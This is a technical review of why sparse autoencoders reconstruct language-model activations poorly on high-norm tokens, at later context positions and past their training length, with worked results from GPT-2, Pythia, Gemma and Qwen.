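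People who work with an existing dictionary can get much of the benefit without retraining. Delisle and Tan excluded every latent with a PC1 alignment of at least 0.01 from the importance ranking, which removed 0.7% to 3.9% of the latents in use. Of the 50 most important latents that remained, 77.5% to 96% recurred. This improves the choice of latents but leaves the reconstruction and its error unchanged.

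The new ranking also finds more useful latents. In one test, Delisle and Tan picked five latents from the top 50 and edited them to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, the edits never worked with latents from the original ranking, but they worked in 32% of cases with the aligned latents left out and in 37.5% with a bypass SAE. In Gemma-2-2B, where the original ranking was already reproducible, the success rate was about 64% with all three methods.

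### Whitening

Whitening rescales directions instead of tokens. It expresses each centred vector in terms of the principal components and divides the coordinate cᵢ on component i by roughly the standard deviation along it:

yᵢ = cᵢ / √(λᵢ + ε)

Here λᵢ is the variance along component i, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. Delisle and Tan set ε to a ten-thousandth of λ₁. The scaling factors are the same for every token, so whitening doesn't require storing any values for each token.

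In Qwen, whitening lowered content FVU from 0.323 to 0.196 and the loss from 2.505 to 2.465, much the same as bypass, but it raised total FVU to 2.4 times the standard SAE's value. The two FVU figures imply that about three quarters of the remaining squared error lies along PC1. That error is still tiny compared with the PC1 component itself, and it evidently does little harm to the model's performance. Choosing between the methods by total FVU would therefore have ruled out whitening, even though it was one of the best.

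The choice of ε probably explains why whitening and bypass give similar results in Qwen. PC1 accounts for so much of the variance there that ε is about 300 times the average variance along the other components. Whitening therefore divides nearly all of them by about the same number and mainly shrinks PC1. In Gemma-2-2B, ε is close to the average variance of the other components, so whitening also reduces the weight of the larger ones. Whitening made almost no difference to the loss there and slightly raised content FVU. In GPT-2, it slightly lowered content FVU but raised the loss from 4.114 to 4.136.

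### Keeping PC1 inside the dictionary

An L1 penalty on the activation strengths makes nearly all of GPT-2's most important latents recur, but its weight, β, is hard to choose. Delisle and Tan tried values from 10⁻⁶ to 10 in Pythia-1.4B. Recurrence stayed near 10% up to β = 0.003, then rose to 46% at 0.03 and 94% at 0.1, with no loss of accuracy. At β = 10, only about 8 latents per token were active and content FVU more than doubled, to 0.535.

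The right value of β may also depend on other training settings. In GPT-2, β = 0.3 worked well in one experiment but switched off nearly all the latents in another. The SAE in the second experiment still reproduced nearly all the variation along PC1, but outside PC1 it did no better than always predicting the mean. The failed runs also limited the size of the gradients, but it isn't clear whether that caused the latents to switch off.

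Even a well-chosen penalty mainly improves reproducibility. In the GPT-2 experiment where it worked, the penalty reduced content FVU only from 0.1394 to 0.1387, while bypass without a penalty gave 0.1367. Combining the penalty with bypass gave a content FVU of 0.1366 and a recurrence of 95%.

In GPT-2, starting one latent along PC1 worsened reconstruction, and holding it there throughout training raised content FVU further, to 0.174, compared with 0.149 for the standard SAE. That is almost as bad as the 0.176 of an SAE with half as many latents. With the fixed latent, only about 1,900 of the 3,072 latents were in use. Bypass, which represents PC1 with one number outside the dictionary, kept all of them in use and had a content FVU of 0.144. Delisle and Tan don't explain why fixing one latent leaves so many others unused.

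### A stored vector for each token

*Tokenized SAEs* adds a lookup table to the decoder, with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary:

x̂ = Df(x) + c + W(t)

where t is the current token and W(t) is its row in the table. Each row starts as the model's activation for that token directly after BOS. The idea is that the table reproduces what is common to all uses of a word, so the latents can describe its context.

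On average this works well. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table matched the reconstruction of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents. In Pythia-1.4B, the table reduced the relative increase in loss after splicing from 7.6% to 4.5% at layer 12 and from 15.5% to 12.1% at layer 20, though these SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens. However, the table is large, with about 39 million numbers for GPT-2, twice as many as the SAE's encoder and decoder together.

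These averages don't show whether the table helps with high-norm tokens. It should help with a BOS token that occurs only at the start, because one row can store its constant vector exactly. But the encoder still receives the full BOS vector, so training would have to make the latents inactive there.

The table can't do the same for an ordinary word that comes first. Without BOS, a word such as "The" has a very long vector at position 1 of a GPT-2 context and an ordinary one everywhere else, but the table has only one row for the word. The same problem arises in LLaMA2-7B, where the first full stop has massive activations and later ones don't. A separate stored vector for position 1 would probably solve the problem in GPT-2, but not in models whose later high-norm tokens appear at different positions in different texts.

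### Why no method wins everywhere

Delisle and Tan compared most of these methods on the same texts. The table gives the loss after splicing, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 64 latents | 4.114 | 3.196 | 2.505 | 3.042 |
| Bypass, 63 latents and PC1 | 4.116 | 3.184 | 2.465 | 3.036 |
| Bypass, 64 latents and PC1 | 4.114 | 3.185 | 2.462 | 3.035 |
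| Whitening | 4.136 | 3.202 | 2.465 | 3.041 |
| Coordinate normalisation | 4.129 | 3.201 | 2.656 | 3.038 |

The problem these methods address is larger in some models than in others. In Qwen, the standard SAE makes very large errors on high-norm tokens and uses many latents for PC1 even on ordinary tokens, so the methods have a lot to improve. In GPT-2, the standard SAE already reconstructs high-norm tokens with less absolute error than ordinary ones, so a method that shifts the balance of training away from high-norm tokens, or changes the relative weight of the other directions, can easily do more harm than good. The benefits also aren't additive. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, combining coordinate normalisation with bypass gave a higher loss than using either alone.

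The comparison uses only 64 texts, so differences below about 0.01 may be noise. Bypass with 64 latents makes no difference to GPT-2's loss in this comparison, but it reduced the delta loss by 8% on 256 texts.

The training conditions limit these results more seriously. Delisle and Tan trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, in pieces of at most 128 tokens. Their dictionaries have only four latents per activation dimension, or 14,336 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries they evaluated for a model of similar size have 65,536. A wider dictionary might handle PC1 better, although doubling the width in GPT-2 left the number of tiles unchanged.

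Short texts probably exaggerate the benefit of bypass in Qwen. High-norm tokens make up 1.9% of the tokens here, or about 1.5 per text. If a 1,024-token context also had only about 1.5, they would make up about 0.15% of its tokens, and both sources of Qwen's improvement would be much smaller. Their share of the squared error outside PC1 would fall from roughly a quarter to about 3%, and the shift in the mean would fall from 280 units to just over 20. A comparison on contexts of the length that released dictionaries use would show how much of the benefit remains.

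### Changing the model instead

A model without extremely long vectors would not need any of these corrections. The clearest test comes from DINOv2, a vision transformer that treats each patch of an image as a token. A few patches have vectors up to 57 times as long as the median. *Register tokens* are extra tokens with no image content that can hold the large values instead.

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the patch activations of the standard model and of a version trained with four registers. They also added a register to the standard model after training and redirected the activity of selected MLP neurons into it.

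| Model | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 |
| Register added later, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Register added later, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 0.415 | 0.429 |

Registers nearly close the gap between total and content FVU, but only because total FVU rises more than thirtyfold; content FVU also gets worse. This doesn't prove that the SAEs reconstruct ordinary patches less well, because the variance outside PC1 also changes when the high-norm vectors disappear. Registers therefore make the average score better reflect the error on content, but they don't make the activations easier to reconstruct. Delisle and Tan also left the register tokens out of the scores, much as Gemma Scope's developers leave out BOS.

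For language models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested *gated attention*, which multiplies each head's output by a number calculated from the current token's vector. The gate can then reduce a head's output to near zero without a sink. In models of 7 billion parameters trained from scratch, one gate per head reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 186 and the share of heads with a sink from 46% to 6%, with no change in perplexity. With a gate that didn't depend on the current token's vector, 41% of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 1,884.

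Removing the massive activations may be enough for sparse dictionaries, even if the sinks remain. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained a model with extra normalisation after each block and on the queries and keys. Its largest activation was 92, although 42% of its heads still had a sink. Variance depends on the square of the activation, so either change could remove most of PC1's dominance. But both require training a new model, so they can't help someone studying an existing one.

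In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing a dictionary on a language model with weaker sinks. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with an on-off gate on every connection between tokens and a penalty on the number of open gates, until only 0.22% of connections remained in use. Attention to BOS fell to about zero from layer 5 onwards, while the loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. Cross-layer transcoders for the original and the fine-tuned model both reached replacement scores above 80%. This score measures how much of the model's behaviour the latents account for.

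That score doesn't separate the first position from the others. The fine-tuned model may also still produce massive activations at BOS, since it started from GPT-2's weights and later tokens can stop attending to BOS even if its vector stays long. None of the work discussed here measures first-position reconstruction error in a language model with gated attention or built-in sinks. A direct test would be to train the same SAE on the gated and ungated models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues and compare the error at position 1.

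## Why does error rise with position within the training length?

Error rises mainly because each token's vector includes information from the tokens before it. The first tokens have almost no preceding context, so their vectors vary relatively little and are easy to reconstruct. Later vectors vary more between texts and probably combine more features, which a sparse dictionary has to reconstruct with a limited number of latents. The published curves show the rise, but they don't separate the effect of greater variation from the effect of more features per token.

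### The two main measurements

Lieberum and colleagues plotted error by position for three Gemma Scope SAEs at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 latents. They averaged over texts of 1,024 tokens and left out special tokens. In all three SAEs the error starts close to zero and climbs steeply over the first few tokens. After that the curves differ:

| SAE trained on | After the first few tokens |
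|---|---|
| Attention output | keeps rising, but is almost flat after 100 tokens |
| MLP output | peaks at about the tenth token, then declines slightly |
| Residual stream | keeps rising, and levels off more gradually |

Other models, layers, widths and sparsity settings gave similar curves. Lieberum and colleagues tentatively explain the difference between attention and MLP layers. Attention is most useful for tracking long-range connections, so its output contains more information when there is more preceding text. MLP layers do a lot of local processing, such as recognising short phrases, for which ten tokens may be enough.

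These curves show absolute error, because the scaling uses one constant for all positions, so they could rise simply because the vectors get longer. That can't explain much of the early climb in the MLP curve, because the SAE reads the MLP's output after a normalisation step that gives the vectors roughly the same length at every position. The vectors could still be more alike at the start, which would make them easier to reconstruct there.

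Gao and colleagues also found later tokens harder to reconstruct, using TopK SAEs and contexts of 64 tokens. That is too short to show a plateau like the one in Gemma's attention outputs. They scaled every vector to length 1 and divided the error by that of always predicting the mean, but their description fits either one baseline for all positions or a separate one for each. The choice matters even for vectors of equal length. If all vectors have length 1, their variance at position t is

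v(t) = 1 − ‖x̄ₜ‖²

where x̄ₜ is the mean vector at that position. The more alike the vectors are, the longer their mean and the smaller their variance. Scaling to length 1 therefore doesn't stop early tokens from having an easier target.

### More features, or only more variation?

Gao and colleagues suggest that the residual stream simply contains more features at later positions. A simple model shows what this would predict. Suppose a vector is the sum of n features at right angles to each other, each with squared length s, and suppose that different texts have different features, so that the variance is about ns. A TopK dictionary that spends one latent on each feature can represent k of them, which leaves

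e = (n − k)s

e / v ≈ 1 − k/n

With k = 32, increasing the number of features from 40 to 64 raises the absolute error from 8s to 32s and the relative error from 20% to 50%. If the number of features stays at 40 and s doubles, the absolute error doubles but the relative error remains 20%. Dividing the error at each position by the variance at that position would therefore distinguish the two cases.

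In one Pythia-160M SAE, relative error may hardly rise at all beyond the first hundred or so tokens, though the evidence is limited and indirect. When Delisle and Tan scored that SAE at several context lengths, the share of the variance outside PC1 that it failed to explain fell slightly as contexts got longer.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how varied the vectors are at each position in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took the vectors at one position from many texts, scaled them to length 1, and calculated an effective number of dimensions:

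d(t) = 1 / mean over pairs of different texts of (x · x′)²

d(t) is 1 if every text has the same vector at position t, and k if the vectors spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. The measured d(t) increased steadily with position. Shuffling the positions within each text made d(t) nearly constant, so the increase depends on token position.

Lubana and colleagues' result directly supports the claim that vectors from different texts spread out as context accumulates. It doesn't quite establish their conclusion that later activations need more concepts to explain them, because the measurement compares texts with each other and never counts the features in a single vector. For example, many thousands of texts could be spread evenly over a hundred topics, with each text's vector pointing in its topic's direction and the hundred directions at right angles to each other. The effective dimension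 would then be about 100, but one latent would be enough for each vector.

This spreading out probably explains the steepest part of the curve. In Gemma, the first token after BOS can attend only to BOS and itself, so that position has at most one distinct vector per vocabulary token. A large dictionary can come close to memorising the common ones. *Tokenized SAEs* found that the most frequent tokens tend to get their own latents, while rarer tokens share them. It also found latents for single tokens mostly in early layers and latents for pairs of tokens in later ones. Both kinds would work well at the first few positions. After that, the number of possible contexts grows too quickly for the dictionary to memorise them.

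Early tokens are easy to reconstruct even though they are rare in training. In a 1,024-token context, the first ten positions supply about 1% of the vectors, so training a dictionary to minimise average error does little to favour them. If rarity in training were the main influence on the curve, error would fall with position.

Position in the context may be confused with position in the document. If the test texts begin where documents begin, their first tokens include many titles, headings and stock openings, which are repetitive regardless of how the model processes them. A procedure in *Tokenized SAEs* could remove this problem. *Tokenized SAEs* compares each token's normal vector in GPT-2 with the one the model produces when given only the last n tokens, to see how much the vectors depend on distant text. Measuring SAE error on the same truncated inputs would hold the token fixed and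 change only the amount of context. GPT-2 would be a poor choice for this because it adds a learned vector for each absolute position, and truncation would change that vector too.

### A limited number of latents

A TopK SAE uses k latents for each token, and some of these describe position. In Gao and colleagues' SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the two most frequently active latents were always the same pair. One is more active towards the end of the context and is active on about 40% of tokens. The other is more active towards the beginning, except at the first position, and is active on about 35%. Gao and colleagues think both would be active more often if TopK didn't cut off their weaker activations.

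wesg (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, goes further. GPT-2 small's position vectors span about 20 dimensions, so representing the position exactly could take 20 active latents. That would use up a large part of a budget of 32. But early tokens have a position to represent as well, so this cost should raise the whole curve and not just its later part.

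The JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope have no fixed limit on the number of active latents, but their error still rises, possibly because the training loss penalizes each active latent. For the SAEs in the main plot, the sparsity weight λ was 0.001 and training scaled the vectors to a mean squared length of 1. Activating a latent therefore lowers the loss only if it removes at least about 0.1% of the mean squared length from the error. If a later token has a hundred weak features that each contribute 0.08%, the loss is lowest when the SAE represents none of them. The error then grows by 8% of the mean squared length and L0 doesn't change. With stronger features L0 would grow instead, so it would be useful to plot L0 alongside the error for the same SAEs.

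Lubana and colleagues describe the problem more generally by treating the sparsity penalty as a prior, an assumption made before the vector is known about which latents are likely to be active. The penalty has the same form at every token, so the prior implies the same distribution of L0 at every position. TopK enforces this strictly, while JumpReLU only encourages it, so an input with many strong features can still have a higher L0.

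A wider dictionary doesn't seem to remove the difficulty. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) compared Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths and similar L0 on the same tokens. Multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, so the larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as the smaller ones. This fits the similar position curves Lieberum and colleagues found across widths.

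Because of the Gemma Scope curves, Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens of each 1,024-token context to remove the effect of position, which left about 247,000 vectors. Some of the remaining tokens were still consistently much harder to reconstruct than others. At the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, a linear function of the activation vector predicted between 70% and 95% of the variation in squared error. Position is therefore only one reason a token is hard to reconstruct, and perhaps not an independent one. One test would be to fit the same linear function on tokens after position 200 and apply it to the first 50. If it correctly predicted their lower error, early tokens would be easy for the same reasons that some late tokens are.

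### Would it help to remember earlier tokens?

An SAE encodes each vector separately, although neighbouring vectors have a lot in common. Lubana and colleagues found that the best combination of the 500 preceding vectors could reproduce up to 80% of the variance of the current one. This overstates how well the earlier vectors predict the current one, because the calculation fits the combination to the current vector itself. But 500 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would capture only about 22%.

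The current vector already contains whatever the model has carried forward from earlier tokens, and the SAE receives all of it, so the SAE's lack of memory may not be the cause of the error. A memory could still reduce the number of latents needed. If ten latents describe the topic and all ten were active on the previous token, a dictionary that carried them over without counting them toward its sparsity limit could use ten more for new information. This would help later tokens most, so error should rise less steeply with position.

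In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) first tested how much earlier tokens could improve an ordinary SAE's reconstruction. They took the latents active on an earlier token, multiplied each by its own fitted weight, and added the result to the current reconstruction. On new documents, using the token immediately before removed 0.6% to 0.9% of the error in Pythia-160M and about 0.4% in Gemma-2-2B. Tokens further back helped less. Latents from unrelated text gave no gain, so the effect is real, though very small. The test is narrow because it uses only one earlier token at a time and each latent can only add to its own direction.

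Their own dictionary builds the memory in from the start. Each latent j has an activation aⱼ at the current token and a running state hⱼ, and the decoder reads the state:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

Each latent has its own learned λⱼ, which is unrelated to the sparsity weight λ. A value near 0 makes the latent depend mostly on the current token, and a value near 1 makes it retain information from earlier tokens for a long time. Most latents had low values, and those with the highest values tracked the subject of the text.

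Two other designs use earlier tokens differently. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, still encode each vector alone, but add a training loss that pushes a fifth of the latents to behave similarly on adjacent tokens. The Temporal Feature Analyzer of Lubana and colleagues uses attention to estimate the part of the current vector that the earlier ones predict, and then gives the remainder to an ordinary sparse encoder. Luo and colleagues trained all of these on about 500 million tokens, with 16,384 latents and an average of about 20 newly activated per token:

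| Dictionary | Variance explained, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Gemma-2-2B | Numbers the decoder reads per token, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (BatchTopK) | 93.1% | 72.9% | 20 |
| Temporal SAE | 92.4% | 70.2% | 20 |
| Persistent SAE | 93.3% | 72.5% | 560 |
| Temporal Feature Analyzer | 91.3% | 62.3% | 3,678 |

The standard SAE here uses BatchTopK, which picks the strongest activations across a whole batch, so it can give more latents to harder tokens.

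None of the alternatives clearly beats the standard SAE. The Persistent SAE matches it, but its decoder uses many more values, most of them small remnants of earlier activations. When Luo and colleagues limited each decoder to its 20 largest values, the Persistent SAE explained 68.9% of the variance in Gemma, compared with 71.7% for the standard SAE.

Lubana and colleagues got a better result for their own method, about equal to a standard SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, its normalised error was the same as a BatchTopK SAE's on web text (0.139), lower on stories (0.139 against 0.152) and slightly higher on code (0.152 against 0.149). They trained on twice as many tokens, which may matter because the attention module alone had about a billion parameters in Luo and colleagues' version. A version with only the predictive part explained 29% to 40% of the variance, far less than the 80% that the best possible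 combination of earlier vectors could explain.

All these scores are averages over positions, but they do limit how much the curve can have flattened. In a 256-token sequence, the length on which Luo and colleagues trained their Persistent SAEs, the first ten tokens are only 4% of the total. The average therefore mostly measures the later part of the curve. If memory had made later tokens much easier, the average would have improved, and it didn't. (Gemma is the better guide here, because in Pythia the scores may largely reflect high-norm tokens after the first position.)

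The curve could also flatten because reconstruction gets worse at early positions. A Persistent SAE starts every sequence with an empty state, so a latent with λⱼ = 0.9 enters the first reconstruction at a tenth of its activation strength. If its activation stays constant, it reaches only 65% after ten tokens. Unless the encoder compensates, slow latents will be too weak at the beginning of a text, where standard SAEs have their lowest error.

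The independence assumption therefore seems a weak explanation for the rise, at least as far as these designs can test it. Its main effect may be to make the latents harder to interpret. Lubana and colleagues show mathematically that an SAE with too few active latents can still reach low error by using different sets of latents for neighbouring vectors. The reconstruction would then be good at every position, but someone reading the latents would see abrupt changes where the model's representation changes smoothly.

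### Does more error do more harm?

The delta-loss curves for Gemma Scope are too noisy to answer this, though the loss may increase slightly less over the first few tokens. Engels and colleagues split SAE error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. Each part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, which gives some reason to expect larger errors to do more harm.

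But the direction of an error matters as well. wesg compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random substitutes at the same distance from the original vector,

‖x_random − x‖ = ‖x̂ − x‖

and recorded how far each one moved the model's next-token probabilities, measured by the KL divergence, and how much it raised the loss. The test used 2 million tokens in sequences of 128. In the residual stream, SAE reconstructions raised the loss two to four times as much as the random substitutes, and the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large. For SAEs on attention outputs the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Shrinkage wasn't responsible, since giving the original vector the length of the reconstruction changed almost nothing.

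Errors at many positions might have reinforced each other, so wesg also replaced only the vector at position 32. The divergence at that token was still more than twice as large as with a random substitute, and the gap persisted over the following tokens. The gap varied a lot from token to token. At position 48, many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and many others did far more.

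wesg plotted the KL divergence against position in the context and describes the link only as "some relationship". The gap at one layer correlated most strongly with the gap at other layers, so certain tokens are hard to represent faithfully throughout the network. Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern across dictionary widths.

The comparison with random errors may be misleading. As wesg suggested, real activations may occupy only some of the available directions, and the rest may have no effect on the model. Much of a random error would then lie in those other directions and do no harm. Engels and colleagues cite two follow-up studies in which the gap disappeared when the random error was replaced with a change along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors may therefore be about as harmful as any realistic change of the same size.

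This weakness would especially distort comparisons between positions. If early vectors occupy fewer directions than later ones, as Lubana and colleagues' measurements suggest, a random error is more likely to be harmless early in the text. The ratio of SAE damage to random damage could then fall with position even if the SAE's errors were equally harmful everywhere. Replacing the random error with the difference between two real activations from the same position would avoid this.

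An error early in the text can also affect more tokens, because every later token can attend to it. In a 1,024-token context, an error at position 5 can affect the vectors at 1,019 later positions, while one at position 1,000 can affect only 24. The small errors at the start of a context could therefore have a larger total effect than their size suggests.

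## What happens at positions later than any seen in training?

Some dictionaries stop working past their training context length. One widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, trained on 128-token contexts, works well up to about position 128. Beyond that, most of the SAEs activate far too many latents and still reconstruct badly. The cause is fairly clear for the SAE at the model's input. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, and that SAE was not trained on the later ones. Most newer language models encode position another way, so their dictionaries may well be less prone to this failure, but the direct evidence comes from one small model.

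### A replication that failed

Joseph Bloom (2024) published the SAEs in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. There are twelve, one for the residual stream at the input to each layer, with about 25,000 latents each. Bloom trained them on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.3 on this text. Replacing the residual stream at one layer with its SAE's reconstruction gave a loss between 3.32 and 3.57. The loss was lowest at the early layers, with 3.32 at layer 0 and 3.33 at layer 1.

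Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, tested the SAEs for layers 1 and 7 with separate code and got much higher losses. Marks thought a bug was equally likely on either side. Bloom put the chance of a simple bug at 80%, and suspected that Marks had used the wrong activations, texts with a lot of padding, or a different dataset. But Marks had already checked the activations, and the loss at layer 1 was still very high after switching to OpenWebText.

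Logan Riggs found why Marks's results differed from Bloom's. Bloom had scored the SAEs on contexts of 128 tokens, the length used in training, while Marks had used texts of any length. When Marks cut the texts to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's.

Both sets of scores were right, but they averaged over different positions. In a 1,024-token context, 87.5% of the positions are beyond the 128-token training length, so the average mostly measures performance there, whereas a 128-token context has no such positions. In the comments on Bloom's post, Marks suggested reporting the delta loss for both context lengths, since anyone who applied these SAEs to ordinary inputs would soon have problems.

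### Error by position in GPT-2 small

Later that month, Evan Anders measured the failure position by position. Anders ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText in contexts of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model accepts, and tested the SAE for every layer. Each position's result averages about 98 tokens, one per context, which is enough to show a large failure but not small differences between neighbouring positions.

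Squared error, L0 and delta loss are all normal up to position 128 and then rise steeply. L0 and error rise together, so the extra active latents aren't improving the reconstruction.

At these positions, reconstruction degrades most in the early layers, roughly 1 to 4. These layers have some of the best scores in Bloom's table, where the SAE for layer 1 explains 98.4% of the variance, compared with 91.1% for layer 10. Someone who used that table to choose a layer for work on long texts could easily pick one of the layers that degrade most.

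The layer 0 SAE fails as soon as its training length ends at position 128, while the one for the last layer still works reasonably well up to about position 200. The first version of Anders's analysis looked only at positions that were powers of two, where everything above 128 looked terrible. The more gradual decline appeared only after Riggs suggested plotting every position.

Vector length can't explain the failure on web text, because vectors late in the context are very slightly shorter than early ones (excluding the first token). By contrast, SAEs trained without high-norm tokens fail on vectors many times longer than any in their training data. Late vectors could still point in new directions, even at similar lengths.

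Anders also tested the SAEs on two reading benchmarks, with 1,000 questions from each. The task in Lambada is to predict the last word of a short passage. In the Children's Book Test, it is to fill in a common noun missing from the sentence that follows a twenty-sentence story excerpt, so the texts run well past 128 tokens.

| | Lambada | Children's Book Test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, unmodified | 26.6% correct | 41.9% correct |
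| SAE spliced in at an early layer | slightly worse | about 0% correct |
| SAE spliced in at a later layer | clearly worse | about two thirds of the unmodified score |

The order of the layers reverses, as expected from the position curves. Both benchmarks use text from books, so the change from web pages to fiction is unlikely to be the main reason for the reversal.

Long contexts and large activation norms may both have contributed to the low scores on the Children's Book Test. In layers 2 to 5, some of the test's questions produced activation vectors with unusually large norms, and splicing in an SAE greatly reduced the model's performance on those questions. Anders couldn't tell whether these texts were unlike the ones used to train the model and the SAEs.

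Using several of these SAEs together would probably make the problem on long texts worse. Anders spliced in one SAE and then used the later ones to reconstruct the altered activations, on only the first 100 tokens. Even at these early positions, replacing an early layer tended to raise the error in later layers, and most replacements also raised L0. Beyond position 128, each SAE after the first would receive activations that come from an unfamiliar position and carry errors from the SAEs before it.

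### What goes wrong at the input

The SAE for layer 0 is the easiest to understand because its input is a sum of two known vectors,

x = w + pₜ

where w is the embedding of the token and pₜ is the vector that GPT-2 learned for position t. GPT-2 has 1,024 position vectors, and an SAE trained on 128-token contexts sees only the first 128. With 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, there are about 51 million possible inputs, few enough to run through the SAE one by one.

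About 50 of the SAE's 24,576 latents respond mainly to position. Each covers a short range of positions, whose vectors point in similar directions. Most other latents respond to particular tokens, and within the first 128 positions their activation strengths hardly depend on the token's position.

Beyond position 128, latents for early positions activate again, so the SAE reconstructs a late token as if it came much earlier. Token latents also activate with erratic strength, and some activate on the wrong tokens. One that normally responds to arrows such as "->" also responds to the fragment "leep" late in a context.

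The encoder's formula shows how a new position can switch on a token latent. Before the activation function, latent j has the value

zⱼ = eⱼ · w + eⱼ · pₜ + bⱼ

where eⱼ is its encoder row and bⱼ its offset. Training adjusts eⱼ and bⱼ so that the middle term does no harm at positions 1 to 128. Nothing constrains that term at position 600, and if it happens to be large there, the latent becomes active on almost any token.

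The SAE therefore can't reconstruct the new position vector, because it has no latents for it, and it also adds directions that aren't in the input. These added directions must be the larger source of error. If the SAE reconstructed the token perfectly and left out the position vector, the squared error would be ‖pₜ‖². The actual squared error is considerably larger than the roughly 2‖x‖² expected from a random vector about as long as x. Leaving out the position vector can't produce an error that large unless the token and position parts of x nearly cancel.

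Fine-tuning the SAE on a small number of longer contexts might be enough to fix this. At layer 0 there is also a way to repair the inputs without any training. Since the position vectors are known, one could swap the unfamiliar vector for a familiar one before encoding and reverse the swap afterwards:

x̂ = SAE(x − pₜ + p₆₄) + pₜ − p₆₄

The SAE would then process every token as if it were at position 64. If the explanation is correct, the error should fall to its normal level at every position.

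### Does this explain the later layers?

Anders accepts this explanation for layer 0 but doubts that it accounts for most of the failure in later layers. Activations at layer 0 have about a tenth the norm of those at any later layer. If the position vector stays the same size while the rest of the residual stream grows, it makes up at most about 1% of the squared norm in later layers, so failing to reconstruct it would barely affect the score.

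That argument applies to the missing position vector but not to the false activations, which needn't be small. If 50 orthogonal latents contribute equally to a vector, each contribution has 1/√50, or about 14%, of the vector's length. A position vector with 10% of that length is not much smaller than a typical latent's contribution, so it could activate latents whose encoder rows happen to point in its direction.

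GPT-2 also continues to represent position after layer 0, as shown by the position latents that Gao and colleagues found at layer 8. Their contexts had only 64 tokens, so the latent that grows stronger towards the end of the context was trained only up to position 64. It might keep growing, level off or do something else at position 500, but the decoder had no chance to learn how to use its value there.

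TopK SAEs trained on all twelve layers of GPT-2 provide further evidence. GPT-2's position vectors trace a helix with roughly two turns over the 1,024 positions, and the average strength of the SAEs' active latents oscillates similarly along the context, with two periods in most layers and four in layers 1 to 3. Zeroing or shuffling the position vectors removes the oscillation. Position therefore affects how strongly latents activate throughout the model, even where the original position vector is only a small part of the residual stream. If the helix's turns are evenly spaced, training an SAE on only the first 128 positions covers about a quarter of one turn.

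The position vector could also explain why the failure is worst in the early layers. Activation vectors are shorter there than in later layers, so the position vector makes up a larger share of them. Since neighbouring position vectors are similar, an SAE could plausibly continue to work for a while after position 128, as the one for the last layer does.

A more general explanation is that the encoder learns to pick out a few latents from thousands of overlapping ones only for the kinds of vectors it is trained on. Any unfamiliar input could then cause false activations. The position vector would be one source of unfamiliarity, and the amount of preceding text could be another, since a token at position 600 follows far more text than any token in training.

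Giving GPT-2 a 100-token text with its positions numbered from 501 to 600 should separate the two explanations. The SAE would have been trained on that much context but not on those position vectors. If the error in the later layers still rose steeply, that would mostly answer Anders's doubt. If it stayed low, the longer context would be the more likely cause. Gao and colleagues already use a small version of this test when they write token patterns that describe when a latent is active. They insert a padding token at the start of the text to check whether the latent depends on absolute position.

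### Models that encode position by rotation

Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use *rotary* position encoding, which adds nothing to the residual stream. Each attention head instead rotates its queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. If Rₜ is the rotation for position t, the score between a query q at position t and a key k at position s is

(Rₜq) · (Rₛk) = q · (Rₛ₋ₜk)

In a model with relative position encoding, the positions of two tokens affect their attention score only through the distance between them. The model has no separate vector for position 600, so a dictionary never has to reconstruct one.

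After Riggs's discovery, Marks made the same plot for an SAE trained on layer 1 of Pythia-70M and found no breakdown beyond 128 tokens. Marks suggested that the position encoding might be responsible, but also pointed out that the Pythia SAE was trained on sequences of varying length, up to 128 tokens, with the shorter ones padded on the left. Another commenter thought that learned position vectors and short training contexts together cause GPT-2's SAEs to fail, and that changing either would prevent the failure.

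The encoding seems the better explanation to me. Varying the length between 1 and 128 gives the SAE no examples from later positions, so I doubt that this alone would prepare it for them. But the two SAEs also come from different models with different training data, and a fair test would change only one thing at a time. Delisle and Tan scored a Pythia-160M SAE on contexts of up to 2,049 tokens and found that content FVU fell slightly, but this would be further evidence only if the SAE's training contexts were much shorter.

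Models with rotary encoding still have some information about position. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over t tokens gives the first token a weight of 1/t, so the head's output indicates roughly how far into the text the current token is. This weight changes little after the training length, however, since it falls from 1 to 0.008 over the first 128 positions and then only to 0.001 over the next 900 or so.

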